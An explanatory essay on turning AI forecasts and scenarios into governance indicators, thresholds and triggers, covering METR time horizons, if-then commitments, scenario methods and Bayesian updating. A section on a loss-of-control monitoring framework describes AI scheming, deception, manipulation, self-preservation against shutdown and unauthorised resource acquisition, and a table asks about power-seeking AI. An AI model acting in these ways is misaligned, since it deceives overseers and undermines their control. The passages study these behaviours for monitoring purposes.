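# Turning AI Scenario Forecasts into Indicators for Governance Decisions

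## What does it take for a forecast to drive a decision?

AI forecasters estimate how much computing power developers will use, what their systems will be able to do, and how quickly people and firms will adopt them. They draw on expert surveys, prediction markets, trend lines and models of the growth in computing power, and some write scenarios, which are narrative accounts of how events might unfold. Governments, AI companies and funders read this work because many of their decisions take years to carry out. To act on a forecast, they need an indicator they can observe today and a plan for what they will do when it reaches a certain level.

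Suppose someone forecasts that AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) will soon complete tasks that take a skilled person a week. This doesn't help an official at a regulator decide what to do, because the forecast doesn't specify which tasks count, how often the agent must succeed, who will check, or what anyone should be required to do once it happens.

AI agents may already be able to complete week-long tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published new measurements on 20 November for METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a press account of these measurements, which says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. By contrast, the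 October 2026 figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimate that its agents succeeded on 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. Both accounts can be right, since METR uses its own suite of tasks and OpenAI looks at its own research work. But a rule that took effect "when agents complete week-long tasks" would already apply under the reported METR results and be far from applying under OpenAI's figures.

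Even an exact probability would not be enough for the official to decide. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, observe that decision-makers have long underused forecasts. One reason they give is that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20 percent chance of happening learns little about whether a particular action would change that chance. Two people can also accept the same forecast and choose differently because they want different things or tolerate different risks.

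### The chain from forecast to decision

Making a prediction usable takes a series of steps, starting with a forecast or a scenario. A forecast gives the probability of an event or value by a given date, such as a 60 percent chance that an AI agent completes week-long software projects by the end of next year. A scenario describes one coherent way the future could unfold, with or without a probability.

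The user then needs an indicator, something observable that gives evidence about which scenario is unfolding or how close a danger is. For the week-long forecast, the obvious candidate is the length of task that agents complete. Leading indicators, such as orders for computer chips, move before the change that matters, while lagging indicators, such as the unemployment rate, move only afterwards.

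Measuring the indicator then requires deciding who runs the test, on which systems, how often and with what margin of error. The margin can be very wide. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could do tasks that take humans 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That result could not show whether the model was above or below a limit of 24 hours. On frequency, Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will arrive too late to inform decisions if the largest changes come in the late 2020s.

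A threshold is the level of the indicator, or the described condition, at which a response is due. The response is what the decision-maker then does, such as delaying a release or ordering an outside inspection, and a threshold together with its response makes a trigger. A trigger can fail by causing a false alarm, which means acting when the danger was not coming, or a miss, which means failing to act when it was. It must also leave enough lead time, which is the time between the trigger and the moment the response must be in place. Faisal gives 3.6 months as the current doubling time of the task lengths in METR's measurements. If that pace held for two years, the length would grow roughly a hundredfold, so a regulator that needs two years to set up an inspection regime must start before the indicator reaches the dangerous level.

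The last step in the chain is revision, which means revisiting the forecast, the indicator or the threshold when events show that one of them was wrong. Sarma and colleagues, who are wary of triggers that act automatically, propose two that tell officials when to revise but not what policy action to take. They say planners should rethink the assumptions behind their slower scenarios if AI systems autonomously complete software projects of several weeks, or if more than 50 percent of AI research becomes substantially automated.

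### Compute, capabilities and adoption

Most of the indicators that people propose for AI count computing power, test what models can do, or track how widely people use them.

In AI, "compute" means computing resources. Developers train a model by running calculations over a huge body of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. Training compute is the total number of those calculations. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOPS, with a capital S for "per second", measures the speed of the hardware. The two are easy to confuse, and Sarma and colleagues use FLOPS in a footnote about training compute. Training compute is speed multiplied by time, so ten thousand chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

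A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but is no longer. A law needs a more stable criterion, and training compute is a natural candidate because officials can observe it more easily than most other properties of a model. Sarma and colleagues still call it a crude measure, since models trained with the same amount of compute can differ in ability.

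Capabilities are what a model can do. Testers usually compare models' capabilities with a benchmark, a set of tasks scored by the same rule for every model. MMLU, for example, tests knowledge in 57 subjects. Some organisations combine many benchmarks into a capabilities index, which gives each model a single score.

A score of 86 percent on an exam has no obvious meaning for a ministry. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the time horizon as a measure in human terms. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the procedure. Testers run each model about eight times on every task and time people on the same tasks. They then fit a logistic curve that links the model's chance of success to the logarithm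 of the human time. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. The chart in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also shows 80 percent horizons, which are shorter. With β at 1, to take a simple case, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours has an 80 percent horizon of only 10.

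A headline figure of "a week" means that the AI has an even chance of succeeding at tasks that take a person a week, regardless of how long the AI itself runs. An employer would want a higher success rate, but a regulator worried about an attacker who can try again might care about a much lower one.

In Lee's summary of the METR chart, the measure rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and thought the doubling time might have shortened since 2024. These figures come from software tasks with answers that testers could check. METR's November update added more open-ended work, on which the results were weaker. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on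 Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

Adoption is how much people and firms use AI. Sarma and colleagues suggest tracking how many companies deploy it, what share of software developers use AI assistants, and how often they use them for different kinds of task. Statistics on productivity, wages and jobs measure later effects. Adoption usually lags capability, but adoption by AI researchers can be an early sign of further gains. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, up 62 percent in a month. That figure is weak evidence about AI's effect on the wider economy, but much better evidence that AI may be speeding up AI research. Sarma and colleagues regard that speed-up as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability.

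The requirements for an indicator depend on the decision it informs. A legislature or regulator can impose licences and legal duties, such as an obligation to register a model or report test results. It needs a quantity that a company can check in advance to avoid breaking the law and that a court can verify afterwards. A company needs evidence before launch to decide whether to release a model, to whom and with what safeguards. Funders, whether governments, foundations or investors, can pay in instalments and change course between them, so they can probably accept rougher measurements.

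### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment sets out how a developer will respond if an AI model reaches a certain threshold, before anyone knows when that will happen. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea with METR in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank on international affairs. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must delay deployment or even development until safeguards Y are in place. Companies can make these commitments voluntarily, and regulators could in principle enforce them.

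Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and the worry is that a model could take the place of an expert adviser. The "if" is a model that can guide a malicious person to a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Footnotes roughly define this person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise in the field, and a substantial chance as, for instance, one above 10 percent. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

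This capability is hard to measure directly. To settle the question, testers would have to give novices the model and some basic equipment and see whether they succeed in building and releasing the weapon, but nobody can run that experiment. Testers mostly use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may or may not be near it. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, with safeguards required when tests suggest that the capability is fairly close, before anyone has clearly shown it.

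The form appeals to him because people who disagree about when a capability will arrive can sign the same text, since they have to agree only on what should happen if it does. Someone who expects the capability next year will expect the commitment to lead to safeguards soon, while someone who expects it in thirty years, or never, will expect to do little beyond running the tests.

This advantage is real but limited, because some of the disagreement about timing becomes a disagreement about where to set the threshold. A buffer wide enough to reassure the first person may trigger costly safeguards that the second considers a false alarm. Karnofsky concedes that tests will probably never rule out a dangerous capability, and that people who think the risk is huge and imminent are unlikely to find the framework cautious enough. He also doesn't recommend it for harms that build up through many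 small incidents, where he thinks noticing and reacting may work better than making commitments in advance.

Forecasts are still useful under such a commitment, because a company that expects the capability in a given number of years can work out when it must start hiring and building. Anthropic says it organised its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, around conditional promises of this kind. Published promises can also be revised. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which reviews the version that replaced that policy in February 2026, recounts that the original included a commitment to pause.

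### Matching the decision to the evidence

If-then commitments suit dangers that a developer can prevent before release. Other decisions need different evidence, and Sarma and colleagues sort them by the stage that AI has to reach before a response makes sense. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Later, products and workflows incorporate it, and later still its effects become measurable in productivity, jobs or national security. The gaps between stages can be long. American factories saw productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after they began to adopt it, although ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. The RAND team defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect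 on labour until 2045 may both be correct, because they are predicting different stages. Confusing the stages has practical consequences. In 2024 wargames that the team cites, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they believed they had.

For security and safety, the team wants measures to follow demonstrated capability. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern once it exists, even if nobody can buy access to it. Governments therefore need to test models before release, which requires technical staff and the developers' cooperation. They should also plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines, since the team judges that being caught by surprise would do far more harm than building testing capacity too early. The real-world setting still matters, because practical obstacles may stop an attacker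 from exploiting what a model can do.

Research investment should continue whatever the timeline. Research programmes, skilled people and computing infrastructure all take years to develop, and a government that stops and starts with each new forecast wastes money and falls behind steadier competitors. For this class of decision, the chain has no trigger. That seems right for the general level of support, but the choice of what to spend the money on depends heavily on beliefs about timing.

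All this advice is based on reasoning, and the team presents it as a synthesis of published work with no original empirical research. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked and revised it. They also acknowledge that the categories overlap in practice, since one demonstration of a new capability can raise a security concern and change investment priorities in the same week.

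In their scheme, economic adjustment should follow observed effects. Job losses, falling wages and shifts in productivity are measurable, and if disruption spreads over years, a government has time to see them and respond in proportion. But the team warns that better unemployment insurance, retraining places and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs all take years of legislative and administrative work, so a government that waits for layoffs before starting will leave people unprotected when they most need help. If AI quickly automated a broad range of office work, retraining might not be enough anyway, because comparable new jobs might not appear in time. A government can wait for unemployment figures before it makes payments, but to authorise them in time, the legislature will have to act on a forecast.

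## How do scenario writers arrive at things to watch?

Someone has to choose an indicator before anyone can set a threshold for it, and there are far more candidates than any government could track. Some scenario writers start from what nobody can predict, some from what experts disagree about, and some from a disaster they want early warning of. Few start from a list of measurements. The starting point strongly affects what they tell people to watch, and whether they name anything to watch.

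### Crossing critical uncertainties

A common method in government foresight starts with critical uncertainties, which are very important factors that nobody can predict with confidence. The writers draw each one as an axis between two extreme but plausible outcomes, combine positions on the axes, and write a story for each of the combinations they find most useful.

The UK Government Office for Science built *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) this way. It first tried the method on AI in 2023, with more than 70 experts. It chose five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. The team checked each outcome against every other and discarded the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative.

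For the June 2026 edition, the Office kept the uncertainties but separated labour displacement from adoption, making six in total. It split them because how widely people use AI and what it does to their jobs are different questions. Capability is how far AI improves. Distribution and model access covers how many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and who can use the results. Security includes both control over AI systems and misuse by people. The other three are adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. The team scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5 for 2030. Even a 1 on capability means systems substantially better than those of 2026.

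| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The columns show what a monitor could learn from each uncertainty. Capability splits the five scenarios into only three groups, so an official who tracked only capability could not tell Augmented Growth, in which unemployment stays stable, from Transformation Economy, in which it reaches recession levels. Only labour displacement has a different score in every scenario. But it is a lagging indicator, and many people would have lost their jobs before an official could use it to tell the scenarios apart. The scores are expert judgements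 with no unit of measurement, and an annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access where the main text gives it a 3.

The Office names no signals to monitor, sets no thresholds and estimates no likelihoods. It suggests that policy teams ask how they would know which future they were moving towards, and what they would need to measure to find out. Its scenarios leave out any intervention by the UK government so that departments can test their own policies against them. The Department of Health and Social Care did this with three of the scenarios. It assumed high AI capability and interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about the consequences. The published account of that exercise contains no indicators either.

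Some statements in the stories could become indicators. One is about how long open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, take to match the best closed models. The Office's baseline, taken from Epoch AI, is about three months. In Transformation Economy the lag is about 18 months, while in Open Frontier the performance gap has narrowed significantly. The lag would make a good indicator because Epoch AI already measures it and it would move in opposite directions under the two scenarios.

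The share of firms using AI is harder to use as an indicator. About one in four firms used AI in 2026, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees used it. In Augmented Growth, around half of businesses have adopted AI by 2030, and in Transformation Economy a majority use it, but in Slow Burn only a small proportion have "successfully integrated" it. A firm can use AI without having integrated it successfully, so a survey of AI use will not show whether Slow Burn is coming true.

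The capability stories also specify how long a task AI systems can complete. On the slowest trajectory, AI systems in 2030 complete tasks in software, cybersecurity and similar fields that would take an experienced person days. On the middle one the tasks would take a month or longer, and on the fastest there is no limit. METR's time horizon is the obvious measure, and the Office cites it while warning that it covers structured work at partial reliability. But in November 2026, only five months after the Office published, METR reportedly measured a horizon of a 40-hour work week. Taken at face value, that already met the slow trajectory's figure for 2030. At the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would pass a working month of about 170 hours in another seven or eight months.

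The Office gives no success rate, so nobody can use its statement as an indicator until someone adds one. The Office may have meant reliable completion, whereas METR's headline figure is for a 50% chance of success. Also, progress in both slow scenarios slows only after 2028, so even a perfect measure might show nothing unusual before then.

### Combining parameters

Morphological analysis is a more systematic way of combining uncertainties. The writers list the parameters that could shape the future and the values each can take, form every possible combination, and strike out the inconsistent ones. The UK team used a version of this method to cut 32 combinations to 13. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, relied on the method more heavily for five scenarios released in July 2025.

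Its team began with 25 parameters that could change high-stakes decisions about AI, then kept the nine that seemed most independent of one another. Each has a yes-or-no definition, often with a number in it. "Automated AI R&D" is met if AI agents can speed up the whole AI research and development process at least threefold, even if nobody uses them that way. "Powerful open-weight models" is met if the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP are publicly available. A "clear front-runner" must be at least a year ahead of its competitors. These definitions are the most useful part of the exercise for monitoring, because each is close to being an indicator with a threshold.

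Nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team identified pairs and triplets of values that it considered implausible, inconsistent or irrelevant, and removed every combination containing them. It explains four such rules. One excludes an escalating AI rivalry between the United States and China in a world without automated AI R&D, because the team reasoned that governments would treat AI as less urgent without it. Another excludes worlds that have neither automated R&D nor a method for aligning very capable systems with their developers' goals, because misalignment would matter less there. Together these two rules leave five of the eight combinations of rivalry, automated R&D and alignment. A rule about front-runners leaves seven of the eight combinations of three other parameters, a rule about open-weight models leaves three of the four combinations of two more, and the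 last parameter is unrestricted. This leaves 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 combinations.

The remaining steps relied on judgement. The team grouped what remained into about ten narratives, drafted them year by year and revised them with comments from 20 outside experts. The final five are called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, with alternative endings. The team considered giving them probabilities but decided against it.

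Monitors should watch for outcomes the scenarios rule out as closely as for the scenarios themselves. For example, the scenarios rule out a world in which both governments launch projects on the scale the team describes, such as investments above $10 billion, while people still do most AI research. An official who saw this happen should conclude that the set of scenarios needs revising.

Two of the rules are too muddled to use in this way. The front-runner rule excludes worlds that combine a clear front-runner with a narrow American lead over China, unless there is an international agreement. The team defines a narrow lead as less than a year, but its explanation of the rule describes a lead of at least a year. Read literally, the definition also covers worlds where America has fallen behind, so the rule would exclude a Chinese developer with a clear lead. According to its explanation, the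 rule on open-weight models removes worlds without large-scale misuse, but the values listed beside it remove worlds without adequate guardrails, where misuse would be more likely.

Cutting the 25 parameters to nine created a more general difficulty. To keep the nine independent, the team dropped parameters that mainly cause the others, such as an end to shortages of AI chips, or a leading company crossing one of its own safety thresholds without the required protections. It also dropped parameters that mainly follow from the others, such as AI raising American unemployment by five percentage points. This makes sense for building scenarios, because independent parameters produce more variety, but it removed causes that are natural leading indicators and effects that are natural lagging ones. The discarded parameters are therefore worth reviewing for anyone who wants to monitor these scenarios.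 One of them, a billion people using AI every week, may well have come true already, since ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to the Government Office for Science.

The year-by-year drafting also produces another kind of signal, because several scenarios share their early years and then diverge at a particular event. In one ending of Plateau, a very large training run in 2027 brings disappointing returns, while in Arms Race a state-backed run that year brings a noticeable jump in automated research. The results of the largest training runs would therefore be worth examining closely, although a developer with disappointing results has little reason to publish them.

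### From a statement to a measurement

The Centre went further than the UK Office by attaching numbers to its scenarios. Its treatment of automated AI R&D shows how a scenario statement changes as it becomes an indicator.

Nobody can directly observe whether AI agents can speed up AI research and development threefold, because that would require comparing a laboratory that uses the agents fully with an identical one that doesn't use them. The team therefore chose the score on RE-Bench, a benchmark METR published in 2024, as a substitute. RE-Bench consists of seven machine-learning research tasks that human experts have also attempted. A score of 0 means the AI did no better than the solution it started from, and 1 means it matched a strong reference solution.

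The team started from a baseline of 0.75, the best result in 2024, achieved by Anthropic's Claude 3.5, and set a value for each scenario and year. It generally added 0.05 to 0.1 a year in scenarios where progress is gradual and 0.2 to 0.25 where it is fast. For Take-off, it chose a score of 1.21 for the end of 2025, which was also the median prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus.

METR supplies the data and is the closest thing to an owner. The scenarios need one value a year, but the Centre mentions no schedule for METR to produce it. In the first four months of 2025, testers tried newer models on only some of the tasks and with restricted settings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no improvement. OpenAI's o4-mini seemed to do better, but nobody disclosed its exact score, and much of the gain may have come from a single task. The team judged these results too hard to compare and kept the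 old baseline.

The team also never says which score corresponds to a threefold speed-up, so the indicator lacks the threshold that made the original statement useful. The seven tasks cover only part of what researchers do. The team expects the benchmark to stop distinguishing between models before a score of about 1.7, so it would fail in the scenario where an early warning matters most. The Centre calls its yearly values demonstrative. A regulator that wanted to act on them would have to pay someone to run all seven tasks on every leading model under the same conditions, and then decide what score should count as a yes.

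The Centre's other measured quantity, the training compute of the year's largest run, has a better source in Epoch AI's database of notable models. The Centre starts from Epoch's estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 3, which it counts as the largest run of 2024. Compute then grows by a factor of 2.5 in the first year of Plateau and 3.5 in the first year of Take-off, reaching about 1.2 × 10²⁷ and 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2025. The difference is 40 percent, and an outside estimate of a company's training run could easily be wrong by that much. Growth also slows faster in Plateau. If the Centre's slowdown rates multiply each year's growth factor, the difference becomes nearly sixfold by the end of 2027, which outsiders should be able to see. But the Centre's definition includes models that developers use internally and never release, which an outside database may miss. The Centre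 also warns that compute and capability need not move together, so a gradual scenario might have training runs as large as those in a faster one.

### Working from disagreements

Sarma and colleagues at RAND start instead with why experts disagree. They sort forecasters into a few typical positions. Some think existing methods need only more computing power and small improvements to reach AGI, and expect it by the early 2030s. Others think AGI will take new ideas, and their dates run from the mid-2030s to the 2050s or later. Another group accepts that the technology may advance quickly but expects the economy to change slowly. The researchers then look for the cruxes, the factual questions these groups answer differently, and ask what observations would favour one answer over another.

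The resulting table covers five domains: fluid intelligence, R&D automation, economic utility, compute investment and sensitive capabilities. For each, the team describes the state of AI in early 2026, names an indicator and explains which question progress would help answer.

The crux is whether existing approaches are sufficient for general intelligence or face some fundamental limit. If they are sufficient, models should keep improving in fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about problems unlike anything in their training data; otherwise, progress should level off. The indicator is therefore performance on reasoning benchmarks that are designed to reward generalisation and that a model cannot pass from memory.

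This works only if both sides accept the test, and they may not. In the table, frontier models are still well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Elsewhere in the same report, the team records a score of roughly 85 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026, and says it is unclear whether such scores reflect better abstract reasoning or better ways of handling that format. A believer in scaling will take the score as support for their view, while a sceptic will attribute it to the format. To settle the disagreement, the two would have to agree beforehand on what result would change their minds.

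The R&D automation indicator bears on whether AI could speed up its own development enough to shorten everyone's timelines. It covers the share of research and engineering tasks that AI has substantially automated and AI's contribution to new research directions. The second measure matters because a laboratory could automate nearly all of its coding and still depend on people for ideas. For the first, the team suggests tracking the number of experiments that agents run, the share of code changes they write, and their error rates. Only the developers hold these data. The team expects them to hesitate to share numbers that might help a competitor or attract a regulator's attention, and suggests that they agree on common reporting, perhaps with a government's help.

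The economic row separates people who expect quick economic change from people who don't. Its indicators are productivity effects for workers of different skill levels, use beyond initial pilots, and national productivity statistics. The team's evidence was mixed. In a randomised trial by METR, for example, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools, possibly because they were still learning to use them. This row is best read with the previous one, because it takes both measures to test the view that technology will move fast and the economy slowly. That view would look right if automation rose sharply inside AI companies while productivity elsewhere barely moved.

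The remaining rows cover whether capability keeps improving as developers spend more on compute, and whether models can carry out operations that threaten national security. The team included the security row because governments would want to know this regardless of who is right about AGI, even though the row isn't based on a disagreement. This suggests that a monitor built only from cruxes would miss some of the most important dangers.

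Working from disagreements gives every indicator a reason for being on the list, which the UK scenarios lack, but it doesn't supply thresholds. The team attaches none to its table and warns against treating the rows as "trip wires". It points out that AI systems have already passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and that no single such milestone changed policy dramatically. The team's two triggers for rethinking slower scenarios both concern software and research. The economic row has no trigger, although the team wants economic policy to follow economic effects.

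### Indications and warning

Intelligence agencies use a method called indications and warning analysis, which starts from a specific danger. An analyst who fears an invasion lists what an army would have to do first, such as moving fuel and field hospitals towards the border, and then watches for those things. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, applies this method to AI. The danger in this case is that an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results.

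One team distinguishes an indicator, which is a behaviour that in theory would signal loss of control, from an indication, which is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. This allows the list of indicators to include behaviours nobody has seen yet. The indicators came mainly from four closed meetings between April and October 2025, attended by people from AI companies, safety organisations, universities and policy groups. The team also drew on interviews with researchers and engineers and on two tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis.

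There are seven indicators. Scheming means covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply. Deception means systematically giving people false beliefs, and manipulation means exploiting vulnerable users or the system's own operators. Self-preserving behaviour covers attempts to avoid shutdown or correction. Unauthorised resource acquisition includes obtaining permissions or data beyond what the operator allowed. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system competently pursues an aim that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation. Drift occurs when a system gradually loses alignment after release.

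The grading has six levels. At level 0, nobody has observed any indicator. At level 1, indications have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 requires isolated incidents in products, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Level 3 requires consistent patterns across different products or uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm. At level 5, control has broken down, corrective measures no longer work, and the harm is large.

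Setting out levels in advance improves on a bare list, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues put no numbers on words such as "widespread" and "consistent", and they leave it unclear whether level 4 needs all of its conditions or only one. The categories also overlap. An agent that hides a mistake so that its operator won't replace it could count as showing deception, scheming and self-preservation at once, and so meet the condition of three indicators in a single case. The lower levels depend partly on how hard people look, since a year of intensive research could produce enough findings to raise the level from 1 to 2 without any change in the systems. The team reports that all seven indicators have already appeared in research and in deployed products, which means at least level 2 on these criteria.

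The lack of past cases also weakens the comparison with an invasion. Armies have attacked many times, so analysts can check which preparations came before an attack and which were exercises. Nobody has seen an AI system escape control in the sense the team means, and the team acknowledges that hard evidence of the potential for this does not yet exist. The seven behaviours are plausible precursors, but there is no record for estimating how often they would lead to a false alarm.

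The team also doesn't specify what anyone should do at each level. It hopes the framework will help organisations agree on responses before they need them, and leaves concrete measures to later publications. The level chosen to trigger a response would matter a great deal, because a government that waited for level 4 would probably be acting after people had been harmed, and at level 5, by definition, the usual corrections have stopped working.

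### Revising the list

The German appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* comes closer to connecting possible futures with responses. It sets out three projections for the next 36 months that differ only in how fast capabilities improve, and assigns a probability of 5 percent to a plateau, 50 percent to continued progress at the recent pace and 45 percent to acceleration. It monitors four drivers: new architectures and training methods, the autonomy of agents, the automation of AI research and software engineering, and robotics. It then lists 19 measures it recommends in every projection and 12 more to prepare for the two faster ones. Those two have a combined probability of 95 percent, so making the 12 measures conditional on them rules out very little.

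The Institute calls its document a living outlook. Its update system combines a research agent, an expert panel and successive versions, with separate "breakthrough triggers" for re-estimating the probabilities. The UK Office, by contrast, issued its first scenarios in April 2025, based on work done in 2023, and replaced them in June 2026. The Institute recommends reviewing its outlook's basic assumptions every year, but Sarma and colleagues consider that too infrequent if progress is fast. Yearly reviews leave only two chances to correct course before a 36-month outlook ends.

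## Which observations tell one scenario from another?

A review can correct an outlook only if someone has been tracking indicators that would differ between scenarios. Many proposed indicators would be much the same across scenarios. For example, AI improves substantially by 2030 even in the slowest of the UK government's scenarios, so an official who sees an impressive new model in 2027 learns almost nothing about which scenario is unfolding.

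To separate two scenarios, an observation has to be more probable under one than under the other. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable it is, and Bayes' rule gives its effect on what a person should believe:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability of one scenario divided by the probability of the other. Prior odds describe a person's belief before the observation, and posterior odds describe it afterward. If the observation is equally probable under both scenarios, the ratio of those probabilities is 1 and the odds don't change. This holds even if the observation would be very surprising under both, although that may be a sign that both scenarios are wrong.

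### Two scenarios and a signal

Suppose an official gives a fast scenario a probability of 25 percent and a slow one 75 percent. She watches for a signal that has an 80 percent chance of appearing by the end of next year under the fast scenario and a 20 percent chance under the slow one. Her prior odds for the fast scenario are 1 to 3, and the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. If the signal appears, the odds become 4 to 3, and the probability of the fast scenario rises to 4/7, or about 57 percent. Whether that is high enough to act on depends on how much harm a false alarm or a miss would do.

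If the year ends without the signal, the ratio is 0.2/0.8, or one quarter. The odds fall to 1 to 12, and the probability of the fast scenario drops to about 8 percent. She can count the absence as evidence only because she set a date and checked. An official who recorded alarming news but not the expected signals that failed to appear would grow more confident in the fast scenario whatever happened.

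The signal has a 35 percent chance of appearing (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2), which would raise her estimate to 57 percent, and a 65 percent chance of not appearing, which would lower it to 8 percent. The average of the two estimates, weighted by those chances, is 25 percent, the same as her current estimate. If she expects next year's evidence to raise her estimate on average, she should raise it now.

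Suppose a second signal of the same strength appears. If it is independent of the first, the odds of the fast scenario rise to 16 to 3, or a probability of 84 percent. Independent here means that if we already knew which scenario was unfolding, the first signal would not help us predict the second. If the second signal only repeats the first, as when two newspapers report the same test result, the probability stays at 57 percent. Most real pairs fall between these two cases, because different measures of AI progress often draw on the same models, benchmarks and companies.

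The signal's probability under the slow scenario, 0.2, is usually the least reliable estimate, because scenario writers describe what they expect in their own scenario and seldom estimate how often the same thing would happen in a rival one. If it were 0.4, the ratio would be 2 and the probability of the fast scenario would reach only 40 percent.

### Asking people what would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies forecasting methods, has tried to find informative observations by asking for these probabilities directly. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, generalists with unusually accurate forecasting records. They asked about human extinction caused by AI by 2100, defining extinction as a world population below 5,000.

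In interviews of about an hour, participants gave their probability of extinction and then named events that would change it, usually at three successive dates. They had to consider each event at least 10 percent likely, in some cases assuming that an earlier event had happened. The result is a conditional tree, whose branches show how the risk changes as events do or don't occur. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with detailed criteria for settling them. For example, they turned a vague worry about AI systems taking over administration into a list of possible events by 2030, such as AI preventing at least 5 percent of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

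Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question. The researchers chose 13 questions for a longer survey, two of them from outside the interviews, and asked the superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each. Eleven experts answered a random three or six. For every question, participants estimated the probability of the event, c, and the probability of extinction, U, if the event happened. Those answers give a score:

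score = 1 − [P(c) × H(U given c) + P(not c) × H(U given not c)] / H(U)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For an outcome with probability p, it equals −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is zero when the outcome is certain and largest at 50 percent. The score is the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average. An event with a large likelihood ratio won't score high unless it also has a reasonable chance of happening. The signal in the official's example would score about 26 percent.

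McCaslin and colleagues found much lower scores for most real questions:

| Event and date | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: score | Experts: chance | Experts: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective, 2050 | 6% | 6.34% | not asked | not asked |
| AI blocks many people's access to money, votes, movement or the internet, 2030 | 16% | 3.55% | 37% | 1.26% |
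| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years, 2030 | 33% | 1.68% | 17% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI that seeks power, 2050 | 38% | 1.59% | 54% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible soon and at low cost, 2030 | 39% | 1.37% | 25% | 0.18% |
| No AI that is both generally capable and aligned, 2070 | 34% | 0.37% | 46% | 14.71% |
| Human-machine intelligence parity, 2040 | 53% | 0.14% | 60% | 4.19% |
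| AI buys over $1 million of goods or services a year by itself, 2030 | 35% | 0.02% | 54% | 0.98% |

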